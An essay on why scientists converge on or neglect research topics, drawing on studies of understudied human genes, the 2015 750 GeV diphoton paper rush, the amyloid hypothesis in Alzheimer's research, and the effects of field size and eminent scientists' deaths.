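Obscure genes could become neglected at several stages. Experiments might rarely detect them, the researchers who detect them might ignore them, or other scientists might ignore them after they are reported. Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, tried to find out where this happens. They took 909 genome-wide studies, looked up the hits in public databases, and checked which of these genes the researchers had named in the title or abstract. They then made the same check on later papers that cited the studies.

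| Type of experiment | Studies | Genes that were hits | Hits named in a title or abstract | Hits named by citing papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene expression | 148 | 18,295 | 161 | 692 |
| CRISPR screen | 15 | 9,268 | 18 | 19 |
| Protein interaction | 296 | 7,919 | 311 | 407 |
| Genome-wide association | 450 | 1,043 | 413 | 319 |

The large fall from 18,295 genes to 161 is not in itself evidence of bias. An abstract has room for only a few genes, and 161 genes across 148 studies is about one per study. The 18,295 genes are also more than 90% of human protein-coding genes. Almost any gene will change its activity in at least one of 148 experiments, so a hit in one of them is very weak evidence that a gene is important.

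The genes that researchers named are better evidence. The hits in the expression studies had received about as much attention as human genes in general. If researchers had picked at random from their hits, the 161 genes they named would have been a similar mixture, but they were far better known. The difference remained when Richardson and colleagues used only one gene from each abstract and when they changed the threshold for counting a hit. Except in the CRISPR screens, it also remained when they counted only papers published before 2003 to measure how well known a gene was. The later papers mostly favoured well-known genes too, or corrected the imbalance only slightly. So most of the loss of little-studied genes happens between finishing the experiment and writing it up.

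Association studies are a partial exception. Researchers named about 40 per cent of the hits. The median hit was already more studied than 75 per cent of genes, and the median named hit was more studied than 85 per cent.

Researchers can have a good reason to name a familiar gene rather than an obscure one. When a gene's activity changes in a diseased organ, the change may be a cause or a result of the disease, and earlier work on the gene can help to show which. But this also gives researchers a reason to pass over every obscure gene for as long as it stays obscure. Richardson and colleagues report that 44 per cent of the genes that one NIH programme had identified as promising targets for Alzheimer's drugs had never appeared in the title or abstract of a paper on the disease.

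### Citations and careers

Richardson and colleagues found that, among papers focused on a single gene, those about less popular genes have tended to receive more citations in every year since 2001. This is evidence against the idea that biologists avoid obscure genes in order to be cited. At times, papers on the least popular genes were three to four times more likely than papers on the most popular ones to be among the most cited. The researchers also examined 602 diseases separately, in case differences between fields explained the pattern. They found a statistically significant relationship between a gene's popularity and citations in only 29 diseases, but in 27 of these, papers on less popular genes were cited more.

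This weakens the idea that researchers avoid little-studied genes as a rational response to citations, but doesn't rule it out. Citation averages leave out projects that never became papers, which also made the reward for new chemical links uncertain. If work on obscure genes leads to a paper less often, those genes could still be the worse choice. Journals may also demand more striking results from papers on obscure genes, which would raise the average citations of those they publish.

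Failure rates are less relevant when researchers choose which hits to name, since they already have their results and will publish them anyway. Richardson and colleagues found no significant relationship between a gene's popularity and citations for studies using genome-wide methods. A team would therefore neither lose nor gain citations by putting an obscure gene in its abstract, and habit may be enough to decide which genes it names.

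Working on familiar genes seems to help scientists' careers more than it helps their citation counts. Stoeger and colleagues tracked which junior scientists went on to lead a research group, inferring this from last authorship on papers. Those who had published on the least-studied fifth of genes were less likely to become group leaders. There was little difference between the middle fifth and the most-studied fifth, so the disadvantage was limited to scientists who studied very obscure genes. The cause is unclear, because well-funded laboratories may both work on better-known genes and help more of their junior staff become group leaders.

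Funding schemes meant to encourage exploration have done little to change which genes scientists study. NIH grants for exploratory research, which don't require preliminary data, supported papers on much the same genes as ordinary grants did. For both kinds of grant, 5 per cent of genes accounted for about half of the publications.

### Are the neglected genes harder to study?

A lack of tools is an obvious explanation. To study a protein, biologists usually need an antibody that attaches to it, or a plasmid, a ring of DNA that makes cells produce the protein. Richardson and colleagues tested 45 factors previously proposed as reasons for neglect, and found that 33 were associated with whether researchers named a gene their experiment had flagged. Among the yes-or-no factors, the most informative was whether a large public catalogue offered a plasmid for the gene.

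However, Richardson and colleagues point out that laboratories make plasmids for the genes they are already studying, so a gene may lack a plasmid because it has been neglected. Some of the practical obstacles have also shrunk. Stoeger and colleagues estimated that 27 per cent of genes had never received one full paper's worth of attention, but that databases already held information that could help in planning an experiment for 83 per cent of these genes. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has since added further clues. This information is no substitute for a working antibody, but it suggests that many biologists could start studying these genes.

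Little-studied genes may also be harder to work with. In *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility*, Eswaran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) compared the 500 most-studied human genes with a random sample from the less-studied half. The median activity of the less-studied genes was about a quarter that of the most-studied (5.5 units against 21.1). The less-studied genes had also evolved more recently, had changed more since the ancestors of humans and macaques separated, and were more often active in just a few tissues.

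Such differences would probably discourage a biologist. If a gene works only in one type of cell in the inner ear, biologists can't learn what it does from ordinary laboratory cells. If a gene evolved recently, flies and yeast won't have a version of it, and mice may not either.

This is part of the explanation, but probably not most of it. The two groups overlapped a great deal. When Eswaran and colleagues analysed 17,353 genes together, activity had the strongest link with the number of papers. On their estimates, a gene one standard deviation more active than average would have roughly 60 per cent more papers, and a gene one standard deviation younger would have about 17 per cent fewer. These effects are modest, given that some genes have more than ten thousand papers and many have a few dozen. The study also didn't measure difficulty directly, and its less-studied sample left out genes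 with fewer than ten papers, which may be the hardest to study.

Genes that are hard to study can still be important. *Human functional genetic studies are biased against the medically most relevant primate-specific genes* found that the youngest genes were the least likely to have a known function but the most likely to have a known link to disease.

Some neglected genes are evolutionarily old. In *Functional unknomics* (2023), Rocha, Jayaram and colleagues chose 260 little-known genes that humans share with fruit flies and most other animals, and used RNA interference to reduce the activity of each in flies. For 62 of the genes, or 24 per cent, all or almost all of the flies died before becoming adults. Reducing the activity of some of the other genes affected fertility, movement or resistance to stress. The team deliberately picked genes that evolution has preserved, so one can't assume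 that a quarter of all neglected genes are essential. Still, biologists could have studied these genes in one of their most familiar animals, yet decades of fly research had left them little studied.

Habit may partly explain why most human genes remain little studied. In 2011, Edwards and colleagues observed that researchers had mostly favoured the same kinases, a family of enzymes, for decades. According to a summary by Phan and colleagues, Edwards's group argued that scientists are more comfortable where they already have skills, reviewers distrust proposals without earlier work to support them, and employers want quick results. These causes are hard to separate, because a laboratory that has spent ten years on a gene will also have the antibodies, expertise and grants to study it.

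Some genes also receive less study because the diseases they cause are rare. Eswaran and colleagues found that genes behind rare diseases had a median of 88 papers, against 139.5 for genes behind other diseases. A funder could defend this difference as a way to help as many patients as possible, but it can't be justified if the goal is to learn what every gene does.

### COVID-19: a new disease and familiar genes

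When the virus behind COVID-19 appeared, there was no literature on which human genes affected the infection, so researchers could in principle have chosen genes to study based on the new evidence. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* (Stoeger and Amaral, 2020) examined 10,395 research papers that had appeared by mid-October 2020 and mentioned at least one human gene. It compared the genes in these papers with the hits from four genome-wide experiments on the virus, one of each kind described above.

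Only 29 to 44 per cent of the hits in each experiment had appeared in the COVID-19 papers. The figure for all human genes was 19 per cent, so researchers had not ignored the experiments entirely. But the hits that appeared were mostly genes that biologists had studied heavily before the pandemic, while the missing ones had been about as popular as a gene picked at random. FYCO1, for instance, was a hit in both the association study and the protein-interaction study. There were nine papers on it before the pandemic, and there were still none on its role in COVID-19.

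The first 100 genes to appear in the COVID-19 literature still received roughly 45 per cent of the attention from June onwards. They were 29 per cent more likely than the other genes in those papers to be hits, but received about 31 times as much attention.

In an emergency, researchers have strong reasons to start with familiar genes. Doctors can try an existing drug at once if they know which protein it acts on, and the drugs in COVID-19 trials tended to act on well-studied proteins. Antibodies were also less available for the missing genes in three of the four experiments, and laboratories can't make new ones in a few days. ACE2, the most prominent gene in the literature, codes for the protein that the virus uses to enter cells, which explains its popularity without any appeal to habit.

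The benchmark is also weak here. Only 48 genes were hits in two of the experiments, and none were hits in more than two. Stoeger and Amaral acknowledge that they couldn't tell how much any particular gene mattered, and that less than a year had passed. They projected that the COVID-19 literature could take several years to mention every gene in the less-studied half of human genes at least once. The study is good evidence that old preferences carried over to a new disease, but weaker evidence that they slowed the search for treatments.

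### A tool for choosing differently

Richardson and colleagues, a team that includes Stoeger and Amaral, have tried to change these preferences with a free program called Find My Understudied Genes. A biologist enters a list of hits and filters it, for example to keep only genes that have a counterpart in worms, or genes that other biologists know well but nobody has studied in the disease of interest. The program shows how many papers exist on the remaining genes, so the user can see whether each filter favors heavily studied ones. It leaves the choice of what to study to the user, because laboratories are equipped for different work.

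The team tried an early version on ageing. It highlighted *Sfpq*, a gene that becomes less active in older mice but that nobody had investigated for a role in ageing. Others had shown that cells need *Sfpq* to copy long genes into RNA, the first step in making a protein. The researchers therefore guessed that long genes in general become less active with age, and found support for this in several species. They published in December 2022, and two other groups reported similar results within about three months. The idea was evidently good, but the other groups' success suggests that biologists could reach it without the program.

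Other scientists have begun to use the data behind the tool. *Underexplored Molecular Mechanisms of Toxicity*, for example, used its publication counts for 19,243 genes to find which ones toxicologists had overlooked. No one yet knows whether such tools change what people study. Richardson and colleagues suggest a controlled trial in which the abstracts of some randomly chosen genome-wide studies would name hits that the researchers hadn't followed up. If other laboratories then studied those genes more often than comparable ones, it would show that some genes remain obscure simply because nobody mentions them.

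## The 750 GeV signal of 2015: hundreds of papers on a particle that did not exist

Biologists have left some genes almost unstudied for decades, but particle physicists once wrote several hundred papers in under eight months about a particle that turned out not to exist. The papers' exact dates give some evidence of why so many physicists chose the same problem at once.

### A bump in the data

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, smashes protons together. Two teams, ATLAS and CMS, each run a detector that records what comes out. Among other things, they look for pairs of photons, the particles of light, and work out how heavy a particle would have to be to decay into each pair. Ordinary processes produce fewer pairs at higher masses, so a graph of the counts slopes smoothly downward. A new particle would add a bump at its own mass. The Higgs boson had first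 shown up this way in 2011.

On 15 December 2015 the ATLAS and CMS teams both announced a small bump in their data near 750 GeV, about six times the mass of the Higgs. The Standard Model, physicists' accepted theory of particles and forces, has no particle at that mass. According to Physics Today's *Prospective particle disappears in new LHC data* (2016), the bump stood 3.6 standard deviations above the expected background at ATLAS and 2.6 at CMS. Physicists usually want five standard deviations before they claim a discovery.

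The evidence was weaker than it looked, because the teams had searched a wide range of masses and chance was likely to produce a bump somewhere. *Search for resonances in diphoton events at √s=13 TeV* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2016), the collaboration's full paper on the 2015 data, put the largest excess at 3.9 standard deviations when considering that mass alone. Chance would produce an upward fluctuation of that size about once in 20,000 tries. After allowing for the range searched, the excess was 2.1 standard deviations, which chance would produce about once in 56 tries.

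*After the hangover* (2016), a physicist's post on the blog Resonaances, argued that the corrected figure was misleading too. The four data sets, from two detectors in two runs of the collider, together gave 4.4 standard deviations before any correction for the search. But the post conceded that the LHC makes so many measurements that a few are bound to look this unlikely.

### Ten papers a day

Theorists started writing at once, although the teams had not yet published papers on the bump and most people knew of it only from a webcast. Gian Francesco Giudice and his collaborators posted a 32-page analysis on the day of the announcement. Nine days later it had 68 citations, according to Scientific American's *Potential New Particle Sparks Flood of Theories*.

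In a talk the following March, the theorist Alessandro Strumia showed a running count of the papers. The last column here is worked out from his totals.

| Date | Papers so far | New papers per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 16 December 2015 | 10 | – |
| 25 December | 101 | 10.1 |
| 1 January 2016 | 137 | 5.1 |
| 1 February | 212 | 2.4 |
| 1 March | 263 | 1.8 |

Some papers described the particle as a heavier cousin of the Higgs, and others as a graviton, which would carry the force of gravity. Many tried to fit it into supersymmetry, a long-favoured extension of the Standard Model, although Giudice thought the two matched poorly. Many theorists therefore approached the new topic with ideas they already had. In his slides, *The γγ resonance at 750 GeV*, Strumia (2016) remarked that the signal "could be everything, including nothing", and that finding simple, reasonable models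 was too easy.

On 5 August 2016, both teams presented new data at a conference in Chicago. Each had nearly four times as many collisions as in 2015, and neither saw a significant excess, so the 2015 bump had almost certainly been a chance fluctuation. Lenzi (2016), in *Search for a high mass diphoton resonance using the ATLAS detector*, reported that reanalysis of the 2015 data had reduced the original excess to 3.4 standard deviations at 730 GeV.

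Counts of the papers inspired by the signal vary. Boston Review found more than 350 with "diphoton" or "750" in the title. CERN's research director wrote of "400+ papers" in *ICHEP 2016* (2016), and *And so to bed for the 750 GeV bump* (Commissariat, 2016) put the figure at about 500. A title search misses relevant papers, and a list of everything that cites the announcement includes some that barely discuss it, so 400 to 500 is about as precise as an estimate can be.

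### A formula for ambulance chasing

Physicists call this behaviour ambulance chasing. While the rush was still going on, Backović (2016), in *A Theory of Ambulance Chasing*, tried to describe it with a simple formula. He assumed that the number of papers on day t is random, with an average μ(t) that falls over time as people lose interest and run out of new ideas. In one version the average falls in inverse proportion to time:

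μ(t) = a/t.

The expected total after T days is then

N(T) = a × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T).

If a is 50, theorists write about 146 papers in the first 10 days, 259 in the first 100 and 374 in the first 1,000. The total keeps growing, but each tenfold increase in time adds only about 115 papers. When fitting real data, Backović added a second parameter that stretches or shrinks the time scale, partly to account for weekends and holidays.

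In his other version interest falls exponentially, and the total approaches a ceiling A:

N(T) = A × (1 − e^(−BT)).

If the ceiling were 300 papers and interest halved every 30 days, there would be 150 papers after 30 days, 225 after 60 and about 262 after 90.

Backović tested both formulas on nine rushes, including the one in progress, by counting the papers that cited whatever had set each one off. One rush began in 2011, when the OPERA experiment seemed to have detected neutrinos travelling faster than light. About 190 days later, the team revealed an experimental error. Another began in 2014, when the BICEP2 telescope seemed to have detected gravitational waves from the early universe. About 320 days later, a joint analysis showed that cosmic dust could account for much of the signal. Both formulas fitted all nine rushes fairly closely. The exponential one usually fitted the whole history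 better, but the inverse one was better at forecasting.

Experiments ended only some of these rushes. "Unparticles", a theoretical idea from 2007, went out of fashion without being refuted, and papers on it declined almost exactly as the exponential formula predicts. Five of the nine rushes settled towards roughly the same curve. Backović suspected that the number of available particle physicists limits the size of a rush, though he acknowledged that the similarity could be a coincidence. If he is right, a rush may grow to much the same size whether the evidence behind it is strong or weak.

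The good fit is not strong evidence for his account of why people join. A running total can only go up, so many two-parameter curves would fit one that climbs steeply and then levels off. The formula also doesn't distinguish between theorists getting bored and theorists running out of ideas.

His forecast was a harder test. From the first 50 days he predicted 271 papers by 1 June 2016 and 304 by 1 September, give or take about 34, provided that no major announcement came first. The later counts of 400 to 500 are well above his forecast. They may include papers that he would have left out, and a reanalysis in March slightly strengthened the signal, which could have renewed interest. However, Strumia's totals suggest that even before March the rate of new papers was falling more slowly than the inverse formula predicted. The middle of February was about twice as far from the announcement as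 the middle of January, so the daily rate should have halved between them, but it fell by only about a quarter.

### How sensible people can follow each other into a mistake

In an informational cascade, people can herd without anyone being foolish or careerist. Abhijit Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagined a hundred people choosing between two restaurants, A and B. General opinion slightly favours A, but 99 of them have private information favouring B. If the one person whose information favours A chooses first, the next person sees that choice and takes it to cancel out her own information. She therefore follows general opinion and picks A, as does everyone after her. The same year, *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, gave such cascades their name.

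Scientists could do the same with a research topic. Suppose a topic is equally likely to be fruitful or a dead end, and each scientist runs a pilot test that gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time. They decide one after another whether to join, and each sees earlier scientists' decisions but not their test results.

The first scientist follows her test result. If the second scientist gets the same result, he makes the same choice. If he gets the opposite result, the evidence is evenly balanced, and we can assume he follows his own test. Later scientists can therefore infer both results from their choices. Suppose both joined and the third scientist's test is negative. She has two positive results against one negative, which makes the topic 70 per cent likely to be fruitful, so she joins despite her own test. She would also have joined after a positive test, so the fourth scientist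 learns nothing from her choice. He and everyone after him are in the same position she was in.

The first two tests are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Otherwise they cancel out and the next two scientists start afresh. So the probability that the herd ends up wrong is

0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.155,

or about 16 per cent. That is better than the 30 per cent risk each scientist would run alone. But if a hundred scientists published their tests and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times. The mistake can go either way, since a herd may also stay away from a fruitful topic because the first two people to consider it had bad luck.

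Bikhchandani and his colleagues stressed that such herds are fragile. In this example, one published negative test can break up a herd of hundreds. The next scientist whose own test is negative then has two positive results and two negative ones, counting her own, and she follows her own. This is another argument for publishing failed experiments.

The cascade model doesn't fit the 750 GeV rush very well, however. Most theorists were probably reacting separately to the same exciting news, at least in the first days. They had all seen the same graphs, and few had private evidence about whether the particle existed. Ten papers had appeared by the day after the announcement, too soon for theorists to have learned much from one another. The daily rate in Strumia's totals is also highest at the start, whereas one might expect it to climb for a while if each new paper had persuaded others that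 the particle was real.

### Following for citations, jobs and tools

A theorist who thought the particle unlikely could still gain citations by writing about it. If papers on a topic appear one at a time and each cites all the earlier ones, the average paper gets 4.5 citations when there are 10 papers and 49.5 when there are 100. Of those 100, the first gets 99 citations and the last gets none. An early author therefore benefits from everyone who follows, even if nobody discovers anything, whereas each extra competitor in a race to solve a famous problem makes the race less attractive.

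Real papers don't cite every earlier paper, but theorists behaved as though being early mattered. Paul Ginsparg, who founded the preprint server arXiv, noticed that they were hurrying to submit just before its daily deadline. *Hints of new particle found at CERN leads to deluge of papers* (Guinnessy, 2015) reports that papers at the top of the server's list of new work get more citations. Backović believed that most ambulance chasers were mainly interested in the science, but he thought ambition also played a part, because success in particle physics depends so much on citation counts. Those counts matter most to young researchers on short contracts, who may be applying for their next job before anyone knows whether the signal is real.

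In the mathematical model in *A theory of citations* (Olszewski, 2018), researchers who try to maximise citations put too much effort into popular topics. The waste is likely to be greater in fields where people are about equally good at many topics than in fields where each person's talent is specific to one. That may be why theoretical particle physics has such sudden rushes to a single topic. A theorist can use much the same calculations for one hypothetical particle as for another, whereas a biologist who starts studying a different gene may need new antibodies and animals.

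Shared tools can draw scientists to the same topic for more practical reasons. In *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research*, the sociologist Joan Fujimura (1988) studied why so many laboratories took up oncogenes, genes that can help turn a normal cell cancerous. She argued that the theory came in a package with standard methods for copying and manipulating DNA. Laboratories with different interests could learn these methods and use them on problems they already had. With the package, scientists knew what to do next and were likely to produce something a funder or journal would recognise.

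A bandwagon like this can last, because each laboratory that joins makes the methods cheaper and easier for the next. Joining can also be a good choice. Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus won a Nobel Prize in 1989 for showing that cancer-causing genes in viruses come from normal genes in animal cells, and oncogenes remain central to cancer research. Even so, researchers tend to choose questions that standard methods can answer, just as biologists tend to study familiar genes because the tools for them already exist.

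Claude Shannon founded information theory, the mathematics of sending messages reliably. By the mid-1950s researchers were applying it to biology, psychology and economics, too freely in his view. In a one-page editorial, *The Bandwagon* (1956), he warned that the theory's importance had been exaggerated and that its popularity could easily collapse. He expected some of its ideas to prove useful in other fields, but only after slow experimental work, because borrowing words like "entropy" would not be enough. His warning is more credible because he had good reason to enjoy the attention.

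The remedy for herding depends on why people follow others. Publishing private doubts would help break a cascade, but it would do little to deter a theorist who already doubts the particle and wants the citations, or a laboratory that has just trained its staff in the standard methods.

### Was the rush a waste?

Tommaso Dorigo, a member of the CMS team, told Commissariat that "theorists should have known better". Many theorists disagreed. Lisa Randall of Harvard told Scientific American that working out what could produce a signal often teaches physicists something about what is possible, even if the signal goes away. According to a post on the blog Resonaances, theorists made no major missteps, given that they had been waiting 30 years for a clue to what lies beyond the Standard Model. Nobody needed all 500 papers, the post said, but the share that were useless was probably smaller than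 for papers on everyday topics.

The rush certainly took few resources compared with the collider. If we assume, plausibly, that there were 500 papers and each took three people a month, they took 125 person-years of work, spread over a large international community. Some of that work trained students in calculations they could use again. The papers did not obviously swamp the field either. Kardos, Moch and Rodrigo (2021), in *Particle physics facing a pandemic*, traced two decades of publications and found only a small peak in 2016 in the branch of theory closest to experiment. But the totals don't show how many of the papers were extra and how many replaced work on something else.

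Speed is a weaker defence, because everyone knew that new data would arrive by the summer. If all the theorists had waited, they would have lost at most eight months on a real discovery. In the meantime, experimenters could use a list of further signs to look for, and theorists did provide one. Strumia, for instance, explained that a particle decaying into two photons should also decay into a photon and a Z boson. CMS looked for that decay early in 2016 and found no excess, which was one of the first hints that the bump wasn't real.

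A few dozen papers could probably have supplied most of that list. The early ones seem a reasonable bet on a small chance of a great discovery, but the four-hundredth is much harder to defend scientifically, even if it made sense for its author. Philosophers and economists have used models to try to work out how many people should pursue a long shot.

Unlike most scientists, particle physicists also had a machine that could settle the question within months. Once the data came in, theorists had little choice but to move on. Alzheimer's researchers had no such quick test of the idea that the protein amyloid causes the disease, and that idea dominated their field for decades.

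## The amyloid hypothesis: when one explanation dominates a field

Two proteins build up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Amyloid-beta forms plaques between nerve cells, and tau forms tangles inside them. According to the amyloid hypothesis, amyloid builds up first and sets off the rest of the disease, including the tangles, the death of nerve cells and eventually dementia. This has been the leading explanation of the disease since the 1990s. Critics think the field settled on it too early and neglected other ideas, while defenders think researchers agreed because the evidence was good.

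### Why researchers backed amyloid

The best early evidence came from genetics. Amyloid-beta is a fragment of a larger protein, which cells make from a gene called APP. Rare mutations in APP, or in two genes for the enzyme that cuts out the fragment (PSEN1 and PSEN2), cause Alzheimer's, often in middle age. People with Down's syndrome have an extra copy of APP, and most of them develop the disease if they live long enough. These findings are hard to explain if amyloid is only a by-product of the disease.

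The hypothesis also gave laboratories experiments to run. Researchers bred mice with the human mutations, and because these mice develop plaques, companies could test drugs on them. Cancer researchers had taken up the oncogene theory partly because it, too, came with standard tools.

Other evidence fits the hypothesis less well. *Artificial Intelligence for Natural Products Drug Discovery in Neurodegenerative Therapies* notes that the inherited forms make up less than 5 per cent of cases. Many older people with normal memories also have a lot of amyloid, and symptoms follow tau and the loss of nerve cells more closely than they follow amyloid. Amyloid may start the disease but matter less later, in which case a drug that removes it after symptoms appear may come too late to do much good.

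### How far amyloid crowded out its rivals

Amyloid treatments dominated late-stage drug development for years, according to *Redirecting Alzheimer's disease therapeutics*. But they were never the only ones. *The highest clinical trial failure rate for any disease in modern medicine* sorted 497 mid-stage and late-stage trials from 2010 to 2026 by target. Of these, 153 (31 per cent) targeted amyloid and 93 tested drugs that act on the brain's chemical messengers. Only 23 targeted tau, 22 targeted inflammation and 20 targeted blood vessels.

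Amyloid had nearly seven times as many trials as tau, although more than two-thirds of all trials aimed at something else. These counts may understate amyloid's share of the field's money, because its trials were often very large. They also leave out laboratory research, where a rival idea has to survive before anyone can develop a drug based on it.

Some scientists say that rival ideas were pushed out at that earlier stage. In 2019 Sharon Begley, a journalist at the medical news site STAT, interviewed more than two dozen researchers who had other explanations of the disease. They told her that supporters of the amyloid hypothesis had for decades influenced which papers leading journals accepted, who won grants and who got tenure. So many similar accounts are worth taking seriously, but scientists whose proposals fail often blame the reviewers, and interviews can't show whether these proposals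 would have failed on their merits.

### What happened when drugs removed amyloid

Companies have designed several antibodies that attach to amyloid so that the immune system clears it away. The early ones failed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved aducanumab in 2021 despite mixed trial results, and its makers later withdrew it.

Two later antibodies, lecanemab and donanemab, did better. *Beyond the Cochrane review* (Bernath, Brosch and colleagues, 2026) summarises their main trials, which measured memory and everyday functioning on an 18-point scale. Over 18 months, people taking lecanemab declined 0.45 points, or 27 per cent, less than people taking a placebo. For donanemab the difference was 0.67 points, or 29 per cent. If decline is steady, a patient who has taken lecanemab for 18 months is about where they would have been after 13 months without it.

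In April 2026 Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, pooled 17 trials of amyloid antibodies, with 20,342 participants. Its review, *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins*, describes the effect on thinking and on the severity of dementia as trivial. Brain swelling, often visible only on a scan, occurred in 119 of every 1,000 people on the antibodies and 12 of every 1,000 on placebo. The reviewers recommended that future research on slowing the disease focus on other mechanisms.

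Many Alzheimer's researchers objected. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported that 15 of the 17 trials had tested failed or withdrawn drugs. Bernath and colleagues argue that pooling all 17 hid the benefit of the two drugs that work. If 17 trials were the same size, and 15 found no effect while two found a benefit of half a point, the average benefit would be about 0.06 points. Some of the failed antibodies, such as solanezumab, mainly attached to single amyloid molecules and didn't clear plaques, so their failure is weak evidence about what clearing plaques does.

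This is a good objection if the question is whether amyloid contributes to the disease. It is less useful to a patient deciding whether to take lecanemab, because the benefit is small even in lecanemab's own trial. Doctors can agree on that figure and still disagree about whether a 0.45-point benefit justifies regular infusions, scans and a risk of brain swelling.

The antibodies also fail to prevent most of the decline. Defenders of the hypothesis suggest that patients start treatment too late, and companies and the NIH are now testing antibodies in people who have plaques but no symptoms. Those trials should be more informative than further debate about averages. If clearing amyloid that early didn't delay symptoms, the claim that amyloid drives the disease would be hard to defend.

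### The search widens

Drugs for rival targets have also done poorly. Bernath and colleagues list late-stage failures of drugs aimed at tau, inflammation, cholesterol and metabolism, and say that amyloid antibodies are the only treatments of their kind to have slowed decline by a statistically significant amount.

A newer tau drug may change this. In July, the Associated Press covered the first results for diranersen in *An experimental Alzheimer's drug shows some promise as researchers hunt new approaches* (2026). Four months later, Volpe's *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* (2026) reported that people on one dose had declined 38 per cent less after 96 weeks than those who had started on placebo, a difference of 1.09 points on the same 18-point scale. These interim results come from a mid-stage trial and from the dose that did best, so the true effect could well be smaller. Success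 against tau wouldn't refute the amyloid hypothesis, since tau tangles are a later step in the same proposed chain.

Amyloid does not monopolise Alzheimer's drug development today, though it may have done in earlier decades. In January 2026 about 192 trials were testing 158 drugs. Drugs targeting amyloid made up 18 per cent of this pipeline, the same share as in 2024, according to the University of Nevada, Las Vegas. The Alzheimer's Drug Discovery Foundation says that 75 per cent of trials now target something other than amyloid or tau.

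### Agreement or herding?

Scientists can converge on a hypothesis because each finds the evidence convincing, or because others have already converged on it, which is called an information cascade. The amyloid hypothesis didn't begin as a cascade, since anyone could read the genetic studies, and the evidence came from several genes and from Down's syndrome.

It is harder to say whether researchers had good reasons to stay with amyloid after the drugs began to fail. Companies did try other approaches, which counts against pure herding. But they may have done so years later than the evidence warranted, and we can't tell from the current mix of trials.

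Success is so rare in this field that the rivals' trial results are weak evidence of whether reviewers were unfairly strict with them. Defenders might point out that the rivals did no better than amyloid drugs, though they should have if strict reviewers had let only the best of them reach trials. But the 153 amyloid trials produced two drugs with full FDA approval that are still in use, or about one for every 76 trials. If tau were as good a target, 23 trials would produce about 0.3 successful drugs on average, and there would be roughly a three-in-four chance of none at all.

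A more direct test would be to give reviewers pairs of proposals that were equally strong and equally well supported by evidence, but relied on different hypotheses. If reviewers consistently preferred the amyloid proposal, the critics would have a much stronger case.

### What happens to a field when its star dies

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this idea in the life sciences. They identified 452 eminent researchers who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at an average age of 61.

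For each of these stars, they took the papers from the star's laboratory in the last five years and used an algorithm to find others on similar topics. It compared keywords, titles and abstracts, and did not use citation or collaboration links. This gave 3,076 small subfields, typically with about 60 papers each at the time of the death. They matched these with 31,142 subfields around similar stars who were still alive.

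They then compared how the two groups changed. If, for example, outsiders' papers fell by 10 per cent in subfields that had lost a star and by 17 per cent in the others, the estimated effect of the death would be a rise of about 8 per cent (0.90/0.83 ≈ 1.08) relative to what would otherwise have happened.

The actual results were close to this. Scientists who had never written a paper with the star published 8.6 per cent more in the subfield after the death, while the star's former collaborators published 20.7 per cent less. Total output hardly changed. The number of newcomers' papers among the most cited 1 per cent of their year rose by more, about 38 per cent. Most of the newcomers had not worked in the subfield before. Their papers took up its central questions but drew on more recent work from elsewhere, much like the successful papers in Uzzi's study, which had a conventional base and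 a few unusual references.

### Did the stars keep people out?

Azoulay and colleagues found little evidence that the stars had themselves blocked newcomers. Only three of the 452 had sat on an NIH grant panel in their last five years, and another three had edited journals. Outsiders seem instead to have been reluctant to compete with such prominent scientists. Outsiders' papers rose by about 13 per cent after the death of a star who was cited more than average for the group, compared with an uncertain 4 per cent for less-cited stars.

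The star's collaborators may have had more direct control through NIH panels. Among the more-cited stars, outsiders' papers rose by about 14 per cent if few or none of the star's collaborators had recently served on these panels, but did not rise if more of them had. Newcomers also seemed less likely to enter tightly knit subfields, although those differences could be due to chance. Azoulay and colleagues warn that all these comparisons are only correlations, because subfields with well-connected collaborators may differ in other ways.

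So the study supports part of what amyloid's critics say, since established groups can discourage outsiders even if nobody conspires against them. But the amyloid hypothesis has thousands of supporters around the world, so no single death would make it easier for rivals to enter, as one can in a subfield of 60 papers.

It is also unclear whether science gained from the newcomers. They published no more overall than before, so their papers on the star's topic replaced work they would have done on other topics. Azoulay and colleagues add that gatekeeping may help a young field build on shared assumptions, and that the chance to lead a field may encourage scientists to take risks. They decline to draw policy conclusions.

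### Too many papers to read

An established idea might also stay dominant because scientists have too many papers to read. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that scientists who can't keep up with new papers fall back on famous ones and present their own work in terms of those. New ideas also compete with one another for attention, so few become widely known.

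Chu and Evans examined about 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014 in 241 subjects. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1 per cent of papers received 8.6 per cent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7 per cent when it published 100,000. The share going to the less-cited half of papers fell from 43.7 per cent to just over 20 per cent.

They also compared the ranking of each field's 50 most-cited papers in one year with their ranking in the next. The rank correlation was about 0.25 in fields with 1,000 new papers a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000. Under a third measure, a paper is disruptive if later authors tend to cite it without also citing the work it was based on. The share of disruptive papers was 49 per cent in the smaller fields and 13 per cent in the largest.

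The main objection is that large fields also tend to be old. A new field may try many ideas, find a good one and then grow because of it, so its settled canon would be a sign of success. Chu and Evans tested this in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* by comparing each subject with itself over time and controlling for the calendar year. A tenfold increase in papers still raised the year-to-year correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing.

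Size therefore seems to matter, but less than the headline figures suggest. A hundredfold increase, from 1,000 papers to 100,000, would raise the correlation by 0.18, which is little more than a third of the difference between 0.25 and 0.74.

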